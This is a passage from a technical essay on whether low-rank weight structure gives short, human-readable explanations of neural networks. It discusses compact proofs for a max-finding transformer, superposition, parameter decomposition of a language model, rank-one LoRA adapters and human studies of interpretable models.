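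In a classifier, the truncation error matters only if it changes which class scores highest. If the truncated score for 5 exceeds the truncated score for 6 by more than the sum of their error bounds, the full network also ranks 5 above 6. A researcher can therefore identify inputs on which the truncated version certainly picks the same class as the full network.

### From fewer numbers to a shorter description

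A "shorter explanation" can be defined as one with a smaller description length, the number of bits needed to write something down so that a reader can reconstruct it to an agreed accuracy. Here the error bound gives that accuracy. At 16 bits per number, the full matrix takes about 263 kilobytes and the two-term version takes about 2. This is the best case for low rank, because the two-term version is short and, with its margin of error stated, correctly describes what the full layer computes on every input.

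Each extra term reduces the saving. By the same count, k terms take 513k numbers, so 256 terms take exactly as many numbers as the original matrix.

The saving grows with the number of inputs, and it grows faster when a model multiplies three or more inputs together. *Scalable Interpretability via Polynomials* (Dubey, Radenovic and Mahajan, 2022) introduces a model called SPAM that learns the low-rank terms directly instead of truncating a finished matrix. In one task, SPAM sorted newsgroup messages into 20 subjects using 146,016 word features. A separate weight for every pair of features would take about 10.7 billion numbers per subject, while one direction takes about 146,000.

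Low-rank pairs were enough for some tasks but not for others. On photographs of 200 bird species, the version of SPAM limited to pairs classified 77.9 per cent correctly, compared with 76.8 per cent for a deep network. On a dataset of forest types, it reached 77 per cent, compared with 97 per cent for a deep network. The error guarantee is also weaker for higher-order products. Their directions need not be perpendicular, and Dubey and colleagues use a bound that adds up the sizes of all the dropped coefficients rather than using only the largest.

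Even two eigenvectors help a person only if their entries follow a simple pattern. A study of very small transformers provides an example.

### A transformer that finds the largest number

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 transformers to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. The networks differed only in their random seeds. Each had one attention head, 32 dimensions and no feed-forward layer. On average, they were right on 99.92 per cent of all possible inputs.

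In these networks, the answer depends on how strongly the last number in the sequence attends to each of the four numbers. The attention scores form a 64 × 64 matrix, with a row for each possible last number and a column for each number it might attend to. The largest singular value was about 7,800 and the second about 13, a ratio of about 620, so the matrix's stable rank is 1.000 to three decimal places.

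Both leading singular vectors have a simple meaning. In the vector for the last number, every entry is about 0.124, almost exactly the 1/8 that 64 equal entries must have in a vector of length one. The last number therefore barely affects the scores. In the other vector, the entries rise steadily with the size of the number receiving attention. One step up, say from 39 to 40, adds about 1.24 to the score, which softmax turns into about 3.4 times as much attention.

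A second matrix determines how the attended numbers affect the answer. Attending to almost any number raises that number's score more than any other's, so the head in effect copies what it attends to. Given 10, 40, 39 and 25, the head puts about 77 per cent of its attention on 40 and nearly all the rest on 39, so 40 gets the highest score. The copying is unreliable only for numbers up to about 6, and about 0.01 per cent of sequences consist entirely of such small numbers.

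Here the concentrated spectrum does lead to an explanation a person can understand, but low rank is only part of the reason. The attention matrix has 4,096 entries, while the rank-one version needs 129 numbers, a singular value and two vectors of 64 entries each. One vector is constant and the other rises roughly in a straight line, so one sentence can replace those 129 numbers. Attention scores grow by about 1.24 for each step up in size, whatever the last number is. The spectrum justifies the reduction to 129 numbers, but someone had to look at the vectors to justify reducing them to a sentence.

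### Turning the explanation into a proof

Gross and colleagues used proofs to measure how good their explanation was. Each proof establishes a minimum accuracy for one network over all 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible inputs. It consists of a general argument that a certain calculation on a network's weights never overstates its accuracy, and a record of that calculation for the network in question. They measured a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations in the calculation.

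Anyone can prove a network's accuracy by running it on every input, but someone who understands the network should be able to skip most of that work. The shorter proof has to allow for the worst case in anything the explanation leaves open, so if the explanation is vague or inaccurate, the proof can guarantee only a low minimum accuracy.

They also introduced unexplained dimensionality, the number of free values still needed to describe the network's behaviour completely if the explanation's claims about its structure are right. For a network treated as a black box, this is 64 output scores for each of the 64⁴ inputs, or 64⁵ = 2³⁰ values. If we know that the output comes from a few separate tables, such as the ones for attention and copying, only the tables' entries remain, about 2¹⁴ values.

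They tried 102 proof strategies on each network. The averages for five of them were:

| Strategy | Proven accuracy | Operations | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 0.9992 | 2⁴⁷ | 2³⁰ |
| Cubic | 0.953 | 2²⁵ | 2¹⁴ |
| Sub-cubic, full attention matrix | 0.702 | 2²¹ | 2¹³ |
| Sub-cubic, low-rank attention matrix | 0.675 | 2²² | 2¹² |
| The same, with plain SVD error bounds | 0.284 | 2²² | 2¹² |

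The cubic proof checks only sequences with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. Gross and colleagues proved that if a network is right on the relevant sequences of this kind, it is also right on sequences that mix their numbers. This reduces the number of cases from the order of 64⁴ to the order of 64³. Together with storing intermediate results, this makes the proof about four million times shorter than one that runs every input.

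The sub-cubic proofs avoid checking every combination of three numbers. For each possible largest number, they group all the numbers that are smaller by at least some chosen gap and assume the worst case for the group. This works only because attention rises with a number's size and hardly depends on the last number, as the two singular vectors showed. This grouping makes the proof about 16 times shorter again but lowers the proven accuracy to 0.702.

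Replacing the attention matrix with a low-rank version halves the unexplained dimensions and loses little accuracy, but it doesn't shorten the proof at this size. The estimated number of operations, which Gross and colleagues round to the nearest power of two, rises from 2²¹ to 2²². With a larger vocabulary, the attention part of the proof would take fewer operations using the low-rank version, though other parts would still grow with the square of the vocabulary size. In these networks, knowing what the singular vectors meant shortened the proof more than having fewer numbers did.

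### Why a ratio of 620 guaranteed so little

The last two proofs in the table use the same kind of approximation for the same networks, but one proves an accuracy of 0.675 and the other only 0.284. They differ in how they bound the part of the attention matrix that the approximation leaves out.

The plain method uses only the second singular value, about 13. The head divides its scores by √32, so the missing part could shift the comparison between two numbers by as much as 13 × √2/√32, or about 3.25. But the scores of neighbouring numbers differ by only 1.24, so this bound alone can't rule out that 38 attracts more attention than 40. The better method bounds the largest difference within a row of the missing part, because softmax depends only on such differences.

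The ratio of 620 is large partly because much of the largest singular value reflects the difference in attention between very small and very large numbers. But the hard cases for the network are sequences whose two largest numbers are close together. In those cases the error has to be small compared with one step in size, and 13 may not be small enough.

A higher ratio did go with better proofs of the same length. For one strategy based on a rank-one attention matrix, the ratio explained 41 per cent of the variation in the share of a network's true accuracy that the proof established (R² = 0.41). The effect was modest: each extra 100 in the ratio added about 0.02 to that share. In other sets of networks, trained on longer sequences or more numbers, R² ranged from 0.22 to 0.42. All these comparisons are between networks that perform the same task in much the same way, so they can't show whether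 the ratio would predict good proofs for networks in general.

Across all the strategies, the trend reverses, and proofs that use more understanding establish lower accuracies. Gross and colleagues identify this as Simpson's paradox, in which a trend within each group disappears or reverses in the pooled data. They explain the reversal in terms of compression. A proof that uses more understanding replaces more of the network with a simplified version. This loses some accuracy unless the network is exactly as simple as the explanation claims. On this view, a low bound measures how much the explanation leaves out.

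The shorter proofs were still useful when it was impossible to run the network on every input. For networks that find the largest of 20 numbers, the brute-force proof would take about 2¹⁴⁸ operations. The cubic proof took under two minutes and established an average accuracy of 88.4 per cent, while the low-rank proof established about 55 per cent.

### Small errors across several matrices

Gross and colleagues had much more trouble when they applied low-rank approximation before multiplying the matrices together. The attention matrix is a product of four matrices, with the table of number embeddings at both ends, and they had previously approximated that product. When they instead approximated each matrix separately and assumed that the errors combined in the worst possible way, their bound on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the proof useless.

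For example, suppose four matrices each have singular values 5 and 1, and their singular directions match. Their product has singular values 5⁴ = 625 and 1, a ratio close to the one in the trained networks. Dropping the smaller direction from every matrix changes the product by only 1. But someone who knows only the singular values has to allow for each dropped part, of size 1, being multiplied by 5 in each of the other three matrices, which could change the product by up to 5³ = 125. Adding this up over the four matrices gives a bound of 500, nearly as large as the product itself.

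The actual error is small because the minor directions never feed into the major ones. This depends on how the matrices' directions line up with each other, which their separate spectra don't show.

Assuming separate worst cases can also weaken a proof that uses no low-rank approximation. Suppose one part of a network adds y to a score and another subtracts y, where y lies between 0 and 10. The total is always 0, but minimising each part separately gives 0 for the first and −10 for the second, for a lower bound of −10. Gross and colleagues partly avoided this by moving the average effect of one part into the other before looking for worst cases. Without this step, their sub-cubic proof established an accuracy of only 0.349, about half the figure it established with the step.

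They avoided the larger problem with the attention matrix by working with the product. That is harder in a deep network, where nonlinearities separate many of the matrices. They suspect that there is often no short, human-readable reason why small errors fail to build up. If so, every matrix in a network could be close to low rank without there being a short proof of what the network does. (Whether the small errors change the network's behaviour is a different question, and one for experiments.)

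One way to reduce the error is to replace the worst case with an estimate of the typical case, as Gross and colleagues suggest for future work. In the earlier example with 512 inputs, the error would fall from 5.12 to about 0.32. But the result would no longer be guaranteed to hold for every input.

### Compact proofs for other tasks

Gross and colleagues acknowledge that their task was a toy problem, that they couldn't simplify the copying part much, and that the proofs gave no qualitatively new insights. They planned to study modular addition next, the remainder task from *The Grokked Illusion*, with networks that include a feed-forward layer.

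*Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) takes up that problem. In 2023, Nanda and colleagues had studied a one-layer transformer that does modular addition. They found low-rank features in all its parts and worked out an algorithm that a person could follow, but didn't explain how the feed-forward layer carried out its part. The 2024 paper explains the layer as a form of numerical integration, which approximates the area under a curve by adding up many small pieces. Low rank had shown which directions mattered, but what the nonlinear layer did with them had to be explained separately.

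*Modular addition without black-boxes* also criticises a later study by Zhong and colleagues, who found a formula for how the feed-forward layer behaves in related networks. According to the paper, they didn't give enough evidence that the trained networks follow that formula rather than another algorithm with similar results.

Compact proofs can help settle such disputes. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) studies networks that learn to combine two elements of a finite group, for example two rotations of a square into one. Earlier researchers had proposed two algorithms for the same model and task. The paper proposes a third explanation, based on symmetries that the network approximately preserves, and converts the competing explanations into proofs. The new explanation gives shorter proofs and tighter bounds than the earlier ones.

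This makes the comparison between explanations less dependent on taste. But rank is only one possible source of a short explanation. Here the improvement came from a symmetry, which can't be identified from singular values alone. Gross and colleagues call it an open question whether their approach can work for larger models, since researchers would first have to find faithful explanations of those models.

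### Do people understand smaller models better?

A computer can check a proof that no person could follow, so we need to test separately whether short explanations help people. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 participants estimated New York apartment prices with help from a linear model. The model used either two features, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, or those two and six others. Some participants saw the model's formula, and others saw only its predictions. Both versions of the model gave the same rounded predictions for typical apartments.

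The first experiment had 1,250 participants, including a group without a model. After 10 practice apartments, each participant saw 12 more. Those with a model first guessed what it would predict, then saw the prediction and gave their own estimate of the price. Participants who saw the two-feature formula guessed the model's predictions best. Those who saw the eight-feature formula guessed worst, even compared with people who saw no formula.

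Being able to predict the model did not help people use it. Participants would have been more accurate on typical apartments if they had simply followed the model. But those who saw the two-feature formula followed their model no more closely than those who saw only the predictions of the eight-feature model.

Seeing the formula also made people worse at catching a serious mistake. Both models added $350,000 for each bathroom, so they greatly overpriced an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. Participants who had seen a formula corrected this less than those who hadn't. For a less unusual apartment, with one bedroom and two bathrooms, the groups' estimates differed from the model's prediction by similar amounts.

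A second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices scaled down to typical American levels, gave nearly the same results. In the third, participants estimated every price before they learned about the model. Those who then saw the model's formula corrected its mistakes better than participants in the earlier experiments had. In the fourth, a note pointing out the unusual apartments nearly eliminated the disadvantage of seeing the formula. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues therefore suspect that the formula gave people too much information and led them to overlook the odd layout.

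These results support one part of the case for low rank, the claim that people can predict a model more easily if its explanation has fewer parts. But the parts in these experiments were inputs, and both models have rank one because each computes a single weighted sum. Rank therefore can't distinguish the model that people predicted best from the one they predicted worst. Eight inputs with familiar names were too many for these participants, and an eigenvector may have hundreds of unnamed entries. Researchers who spend weeks on a model might cope with more, and an eigenvector that forms a picture may be much easier to grasp than a list of weights, but the experiments tested neither possibility.

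### A human test of a low-rank model

Dubey and colleagues tested people on a model built from low-rank terms. Their bird classifier used 278 named attributes, such as beak shape and wing colour. Each explanation listed the seven attributes, or pairs of attributes, that most influenced the model's prediction. Participants each saw eight bird photographs with explanations, four for each of two species the model had predicted. They then saw five new explanations without the photographs and had to say which species the model had predicted.

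Each experiment had 150 participants. They guessed the model's choice correctly 71 per cent of the time with SPAM, 67 per cent with a linear model, and 65 per cent with a deep network explained by LIME, which fits a simple linear model around one prediction. Guessing at random would give 50 per cent. These averages exclude participants who got the first question wrong, and cover only the other four questions.

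The advantage over LIME was statistically clear, with a p-value of about 0.0002. The advantage over the linear model was less certain, with a p-value of 0.038 in a one-sided test, which looks only for an improvement, and about 0.076 in a two-sided test. SPAM's explanations also contained more information. On average, about three of the seven terms were pairs, so participants saw about ten attribute names instead of seven. Dubey and colleagues checked whether longer explanations generally helped, and found that accuracy was highest at seven terms for both SPAM and LIME.

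But participants never saw the low-rank directions. SPAM's weight for attributes i and j is

$$\sum_{l} \lambda_l\,u_{li}\,u_{lj},$$

where u_{li} is the entry for attribute i in direction l. This sum is one entry of the reassembled interaction matrix. The low-rank form makes the model practical to train, but a full-rank matrix with the same entries would give people exactly the same explanations.

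Dubey and colleagues also didn't always restrict their models to low rank. They tried between 25 and 1,600 directions, and used 800 in one experiment on the bird data, although a symmetric matrix for 278 attributes can't have a rank above 278. Using 800 directions can still save parameters, because they propose sharing one set among all 200 species, but it doesn't force the matrix for any one species to have low rank. The learned coefficients did fall quickly. On the curve that Dubey and colleagues fitted to them, the tenth is about 1/400 the size of the first. The effective rank for each species may therefore have been low, but the experiment with people didn't vary it.

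Sparsity, meaning that most weights are zero, may explain more of why the model was readable. In a separate test on the bird data, Dubey and colleagues found that about 6 per cent of the possible pairs were enough for competitive accuracy. That is still more than 2,000 pairs, but each has a name, and an explanation of one prediction can list the few that matter most.

*tensorFM* (2026) also presents low-rank interactions in this form, with a heatmap of the 36 strongest three-way interactions. It describes its learned interactions as directly interpretable. To check them, it compares their ranking with one based on mutual information, a measure of statistical dependence, in the training data. The rankings agreed more than random orderings would, which is evidence that the interactions reflect the data. The comparison doesn't test whether people can use the interactions to predict what the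 model will do.

To test low effective rank itself, researchers would have to show people eigenvectors. They could train several bilinear classifiers on the same images to similar accuracy but with different numbers of dominant eigenvalues, then ask participants to predict the classifiers' scores for new images. The test should include images on which a large positive term and a large negative term cancel.

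## Low-rank parts that hold several mechanisms

Because of superposition, a small effective rank does not limit how many features a person has to understand. For example, three features can lie in a plane, which has only two dimensions.

### Three features, two directions

Take three unit vectors at 120 degrees to one another, each standing for one feature:

$$f_1 = (1,\ 0), \quad f_2 = \left(-\tfrac{1}{2},\ \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right), \quad f_3 = \left(-\tfrac{1}{2},\ -\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right).$$

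Each feature contributes its outer product with itself, a matrix of rank one. The three matrices add up to

$$f_1f_1^T + f_2f_2^T + f_3f_3^T = \begin{pmatrix} 1.5 & 0 \\ 0 & 1.5 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The sum has rank two and its two nonzero eigenvalues are equal, so the formulas based on the shape of the spectrum all give an effective rank of 2. Because the eigenvalues are equal, any two perpendicular directions in the plane can serve as the eigenvectors. No two of the features are perpendicular, so at most one eigenvector in any such pair can line up with a feature.

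It is also impossible to tell from the sum that it had three terms. Two perpendicular unit vectors with a weight of 1.5 each give the same matrix, as do five unit vectors spaced evenly around the circle with a weight of 0.6 each.

A network can make good use of this arrangement. Let W be the matrix with the three vectors as its columns, and let x list how strongly each feature is present. The network compresses x to the two numbers in Wx, then multiplies by Wᵀ to recover the features:

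$$W^TWx = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -\tfrac12 & -\tfrac12 \\ -\tfrac12 & 1 & -\tfrac12 \\ -\tfrac12 & -\tfrac12 & 1 \end{pmatrix} x.$$

If only the first feature is present, x is (1, 0, 0) and the result is (1, −½, −½). Replacing negative numbers with zero gives back (1, 0, 0) exactly. Errors occur when features coincide. For example, (1, 1, 0) comes back as (½, ½, 0), and (1, 1, 1) comes back as all zeros. If each feature is present 5 per cent of the time, independently of the others, these errors are rare, because about 95 per cent of the inputs that contain any feature contain only one.

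The −½ entries link features that may be unrelated. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) call such entries interference weights and consider them a central problem in explaining how a model works in general, as opposed to what it did on one input.

### Sparse features share dimensions

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed in *Toy Models of Superposition* that small networks learn such arrangements by themselves. Their networks had the same form as the example, with an adjustable constant added to each output before the nonlinearity. Each of the n inputs stood for a feature and was either zero, with a fixed probability, or a random value between 0 and 1. The network had to compress the n inputs into m numbers and then reconstruct the inputs from those numbers.

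With 20 features of decreasing importance and five dimensions, a network without the nonlinearity kept the five most important features and dropped the rest. The full network did the same when every feature was always present. As the features became sparser, meaning more often zero, the full network stored more of them, at first by placing two features in exactly opposite directions. Elhage and colleagues explain the difference by weighing the benefit of an extra feature against the interference it causes. In a linear network, the interference always outweighs the benefit. In the full network, negative interference does no harm when only one feature is present at a time, because the nonlinearity removes it.

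They then gave 400 equally important features 30 dimensions to share, and measured how much of a dimension each feature received:

$$D_i = \frac{\lVert W_i\rVert^2}{\sum_j (\hat W_i \cdot W_j)^2}.$$

Here Wᵢ is the column of W for feature i, and Ŵᵢ is the same column scaled to length one. In the triangle, each feature gets 1/(1 + ¼ + ¼) = 2/3 of a dimension, and the three shares add up to the two dimensions of the plane. In the trained networks, features tended to get one of a few such fractions: 3/4 for four features at the corners of a tetrahedron, 2/3 for triangles, 1/2 for opposite pairs and 2/5 for pentagons. Elhage and colleagues call some of this geometry "too elegant to be true" and expect it partly reflects their toy setting. But the counterexample to counting features by rank doesn't depend on the exact shapes, because a network with m dimensions can hold more than m features if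 only a few are usually active at once.

Networks can also compute with features that share dimensions. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (2024) considers a layer that must determine, for every pair among m yes-or-no features, whether both are present. About m^{2/3} neurons are enough to do this approximately, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. For 1,000 features, that would mean on the order of 100 neurons for 499,500 pairs, although the omitted factors may matter at this size. A weight matrix leading into 100 neurons has rank at most 100, so its rank is a poor guide to how many results the layer computes. The paper also builds deep networks by alternating these layers with layers that reduce the interference before it accumulates.

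### Splitting the weights into more parts than the rank

An SVD of W can't separate the three features in the plane, but other decompositions can. For example, W is the sum of three rank-one matrices, each holding one column of W and zeros elsewhere, even though W has rank two. There are infinitely many such decompositions, so a method needs a principle for choosing one.

*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) proposed such a principle. Its method, attribution-based parameter decomposition, treats a network's weights as one long list of numbers and looks for components, which are lists of the same length. The components must add up to the original weights, as few as possible should be needed to reproduce the network's output on any one input, and each should involve as little computation as possible. Together, these conditions are meant to give the shortest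 description of what the network uses on each input.

A component can cover several layers. For instance, if a network stores the fact that the sky is blue across many neurons in different layers, one component could in principle hold the whole fact. Removing that component should then change the output only on inputs where the network uses the fact.

Rank enters as the measure of simplicity. Ideally the method would minimise the sum of the ranks of all the matrices in the components in use. Since gradient methods can't minimise rank directly, Braun and colleagues replace it with

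$$\sum_m \lambda_m^{\,p}, \qquad 0 < p < 1,$$

where the λₘ are the singular values of one matrix in a component. With p = ½, a matrix whose only non-zero singular value is 1 costs 1. A matrix with the same spectral energy split equally between two directions has two singular values of about 0.71 and costs 1.68. The penalty therefore pushes each component towards few directions.

Braun and colleagues tested the method on three toy networks for which they believed they knew the right answer, and it recovered that answer with only a small error. In one of them, a network of the kind Elhage and colleagues studied, the method found one component per feature even though there were more features than dimensions.

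Another was a network that seemed to compute 100 separate functions with 50 neurons. In *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2025) doubt that it does. They found that the network mixes its inputs through a noisy side path, and its apparent advantage disappears without this mixing. Finding a component for each of the 100 functions is weaker evidence than it first seemed, since the network may not compute them separately.

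### From low rank to rank one

The method also took too much compute to use on large networks, because every component was as big as the network itself. Researchers had to guess in advance how many components each input would use, and the method gave good results only in a narrow range of settings.

In *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (June 2025), Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey addressed these problems by making every part a rank-one matrix within a single layer. For a 768 × 768 weight matrix, each part takes 1,536 numbers instead of 589,824. There can still be more parts than the matrix's rank, so the method can handle superposition. They concluded that the method no longer needed a complexity penalty, since the parts were already rank one.

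The method also changed how it decides which parts an input needs. A small trained network gives each part c an importance g_c between 0 and 1 for each input. The method then multiplies the part by a random strength between g_c and 1:

$$W' = \sum_c m_c\, u_c v_c^T, \qquad m_c = g_c + (1 - g_c)\,r_c, \qquad 0 \le r_c \le 1.$$

A part with importance 1 stays fully on, while a part with importance 0 can take any strength. Training rewards low importance values, but the altered network must still give the original output, so the importance of any part needed for that output has to stay high.

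The random strengths prevent the parts from forming a lookup table. Without them, there could be one part per training example, chosen to give the right output on that example by itself, with all the other parts marked as unimportant. Each example would then use a single part, but the parts would reveal nothing about the network. With random strengths, the parts that belong to other examples are partly switched on and spoil the output.

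This version recovered the expected parts in all of the earlier toy networks and in two harder ones where the first method worked poorly. It did not resolve how to group rank-one parts that belong to the same larger mechanism.

### A language model in 38,912 parts

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues at the AI company Goodfire and elsewhere applied a third version, adversarial parameter decomposition, to a complete language model in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (April 2026). The model was a transformer with four layers and 67 million parameters, which they had trained on a subset of the Pile, a large collection of text. Random strengths had missed the combinations that damage the output most, so this version adds an adversary that adjusts the strengths of the unimportant parts to do as much damage as it can.

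They split the model's 24 weight matrices into 38,912 rank-one parts, leaving out the tables that convert words into vectors and back. Only 9,972 of the parts were used, and on average 205 of those, about 2 per cent, mattered at any one position in a text. The 24 matrices can have a combined rank of up to 18,432, so a full SVD could have nearly twice as many terms as there were parts in use.

The number of parts in use also seems to reflect the model. When Bushnaq and colleagues repeated the decomposition with half, twice and four times as many available parts, about 6,500 to 7,000 were in use each time, by a slightly stricter count. In their comparison, transcoders, which imitate a layer using a few entries from a large dictionary, used proportionally more entries when the dictionary was larger, because they split broad features into narrower ones.

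How well the parts reproduce the model depends on which ones stay on:

| Parts left on | Prediction loss | Training compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All rank-one parts | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Unimportant parts at random strengths | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only parts with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Only parts with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

The last column shows how far into its own training the original model was when it had the same loss. When the loss rises from 2.71 to 2.94, the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gives to the correct next word or word fragment falls by about 20 per cent. The important parts alone therefore behave like a much less trained version of the model. Bushnaq and colleagues did not train directly for a good score in that row. They say such a score would have been easy to achieve without making the parts any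 more accurate.

The adversary's results are worse. Bushnaq and colleagues used KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical, to measure how much the adversary changed the model's predictions. The divergence was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching for harmful strengths, 25 after 160 steps, and 40 after 320. The adversary can only alter parts the method has marked as unimportant for the input, so those parts can clearly matter in some combinations.

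However, requiring complete resistance to the adversary would be too strict. Suppose 10,000 inactive parts each add or subtract 0.01 at random. Their total typically has a size of about 1, but an adversary that switches off all the negative ones can raise it to about 50 by exploiting noise, without finding a missing mechanism. Bushnaq and colleagues limit this by making the adversary use the same strengths on many inputs, but they say they don't know how much resistance a faithful decomposition needs.

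### What the parts respond to

To check whether the parts have recognisable meanings, Bushnaq and colleagues gave a language model several text examples on which a given part was important and one on which it wasn't, and asked it to pick the odd one out. Guessing would be right 20 per cent of the time. Ignoring importance values below 0.1 greatly improved the scores. With that filter, the parts did about as well as transcoders trained in the usual way, layer by layer, and better than transcoders trained on the model's final output.

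The filter is reasonable, because ignoring those small values only raises the prediction loss from 2.94 to 2.95. But the test only measures whether the inputs that use a part resemble one another. A part could pass even if nobody understands what it does to those inputs.

Bushnaq and colleagues found that only 15 parts of the second layer's query matrix were in use. One responds to forms of the verb "to be". Another was important at 96.7 per cent of positions, and together with a part of the key matrix it directs attention to the most recent words. Removing this query part greatly reduced that attention, while removing any other query part had little effect. It is a rank-one part that works across several of the layer's six attention heads, so a researcher who examined the heads one at a time would have seen only pieces of it.

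These are good examples of rank-one parts that a person can understand. Some other parts, though, were doing two jobs.

### Why rank one is not simple enough

Bushnaq and colleagues found signs that, in some decompositions, a single part was involved in two unrelated computations, one when its input was positive and the other when it was negative. They now write that rank one is "not enough of a simplicity constraint", which reverses the 2025 conclusion that rank-one parts needed no further penalty.

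A rank-one part uvᵀ turns an input with v · x = 3 into 3u, and one with v · x = −3 into −3u. If u is (1, −1) and the next step replaces negative numbers with zero, these become (3, 0) and (0, 3). Each input activates a different neuron, so the two can have unrelated effects on the rest of the model. Elhage and colleagues found pairs of features stored in one dimension this way, as opposite directions.

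One part can hold many more than two jobs. In general, rank-one matrices that share an output direction add up to another rank-one matrix:

$$u v_1^T + u v_2^T = u\,(v_1 + v_2)^T.$$

The same is true if they share an input direction. Two mechanisms that never operate at the same time can therefore merge into one part without raising the rank or changing any output.

Bushnaq and colleagues illustrate this with a theoretical network that fits 64 rank-one circuits into layers 21 neurons wide. The design comes from the post *Ping pong computation in superposition*, which assumes that exactly one circuit runs on each input. Part of each layer consists of memory blocks. The input arrives in one block, along with a code that identifies that block and a second one. The code adds a large negative number to every block in the next layer except the second, so only the second can become active. One layer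 later, the computation returns to the first block in the same way, and it keeps alternating between the two until the end.

With eight possible blocks at each end, there are 64 pairs, and each pair is a circuit. In the simplest case, each block is one neuron, and the step from block i to block j is a single weight w_{ij}. The eight circuits that start from block i all read from the same neuron, so their weights form one column of a matrix, which is a rank-one part. Eight of these parts cover all 64 circuits. When one circuit runs, its part sends signals to all eight target blocks, and the negative numbers turn off seven of them.

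A penalty on the number of active parts is the same for the good description (64 separate parts) and the bad one (eight merged parts), because every input needs only one part in either case. Both sets consist of rank-one matrices and reproduce the network exactly, but each merged part has eight meanings.

The design proves that a rank-one part can perform many unrelated functions. It doesn't extend directly to networks that run several circuits at once, and nobody has shown that trained language models contain such a tidy structure.

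### Charging more for parts that are always in use

Bushnaq and colleagues responded with a second penalty, based on how often the model needs a part. If importance values are all 0 or 1, a part that matters on n inputs adds an amount proportional to

$$n \log_2(1 + n).$$

This grows slightly faster than n, so one part that matters half the time gets a larger penalty than two parts that each matter a quarter of the time. Suppose each of the 64 circuits runs on 100 of 6,400 inputs. The original penalty is 6,400 for both the eight merged parts and the 64 separate ones. Splitting the merged parts lowers the new penalty from 6,400 × log₂ 801, or about 61,700, to 6,400 × log₂ 101, or about 42,600.

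The penalty could also lead the method to split a single real mechanism into many narrow copies, one for each context. The random and adversarial strengths counteract this, because the copies marked as unimportant would sometimes switch on together and make the output too large. The number of parts in use stays steady at different capacities, which suggests that the strengths do prevent this splitting.

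Bushnaq and colleagues justify the formula by description length, arguing that a frequently used part has to be stored more precisely, but they say they arrived at it largely by trial and error. They don't claim it is the best formula, and they call a general measure of how simple a part's computation is an open problem. When the penalty is too weak, the method tends to produce fewer parts, each with more meanings. After three versions, the method's definition of simplicity still combines rank with a count of how often the model needs each part, which can't be computed from a spectrum.

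### Reading rank-one adapters

The parts so far came from splitting up a finished model, but researchers can also train a change to a model that is restricted to rank one from the start. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, leaves a model's weights fixed and trains small additions to them, called adapters. At rank one, each addition is a column b times a row aᵀ, so its effect on an input x depends only on the number a · x. A researcher can record that number for every word and look for a pattern.

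Ward, Riechers and Shai (2025), in *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals*, did this with Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct, a language model with 32 billion parameters. They added a rank-one adapter to each of the seven weight matrices in every layer and trained the adapters on 1,000 worked solutions written by DeepSeek R1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. Together, the 448 adapters have less than 0.03 per cent as many parameters as the model. For comparison, they also trained all the weights in a copy of the model.

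| Test | Original model | Rank-one adapters | All weights trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, competition mathematics | 23.3% | 50.0% | 60.0% |
| MATH500, mathematics | 83.4% | 91.0% | 92.2% |
| GPQA Diamond, graduate-level science | 49.0% | 58.1% | 59.1% |

The adapters recovered between 73 and 90 per cent of the improvement. The lowest figure is the least certain because AIME has only 30 problems a year, so the difference between 50 and 60 per cent is three problems.

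For each adapter, Ward and colleagues collected the 64 passages that produced the strongest responses and had a language model describe what the passages had in common. In the examples they hand-picked, one adapter responded to the word "Wait", which reasoning models often write when they reconsider a step, another to single-letter variables, and a third to numbers that mark positions in the names of molecules. Overall, the language model classified 22 per cent of the adapters as having one clear meaning, roughly the same rate as for individual neurons in the original model.

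Ward and colleagues see that rate as encouraging, because other researchers already use single neurons for interpretability. But most of the adapters had no single clear meaning, even though each had rank 1, the lowest non-zero rank. The researchers then trained an SAE on all 448 adapter values together and obtained about 2,000 features, more than four for each adapter. The language model classified 62 per cent of these as having one clear meaning and another 22 per cent as broad but consistent.

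We would expect this if the adapters shared their few directions among many features. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the SAE had room for more features than there were adapters and was trained to use only a few at a time. Ward and colleagues also suspect that automatic descriptions often miss a feature's true role.

Their attempts to confirm the meanings by intervening gave mixed results. Removing all the adapters in the feed-forward layers severely damaged performance, and on one test the model scored below the original. Removing all the attention adapters also lowered the scores but left the model better than the original. These results show where the improvement comes from, but not what any one direction does. Strengthening individual directions to steer the model had little effect until the researchers used more than 50 times the normal strength, and then it mainly made the model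 prone to going back over its reasoning. The passages that activate an adapter show when it responds, but the effect of that response depends on the rest of the 32-billion-parameter model.

Lowering an adapter's rank may not bring its features closer to the original model's either. *Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters* (2026) compared adapters of different ranks and found that higher-rank adapters activated more features in deep layers. At every rank, the angle between the adapters' directions and the original model's was about 74 degrees. SAEs trained on the original model reconstructed the adapters' contributions poorly, so someone who audits a fine-tuned model with them could miss what the fine-tuning added. The paper proposes training a new SAE on the changes the adapter makes.

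## When the eigenvectors are not the meaningful directions

Even a matrix with no more features than dimensions can have eigenvectors that don't match its features. Effective rank can't reveal the mismatch, because every formula for it uses only the spectrum. Rotating a matrix changes where its eigenvectors point, which can change what they represent, but leaves the spectrum the same.

Take a bilinear classifier of handwritten digits, with an interaction matrix Q for the digit 5. Suppose someone applies one fixed rotation R to every image, so that each new input is a mixture of all 784 pixels, and rotates the network to match. Then

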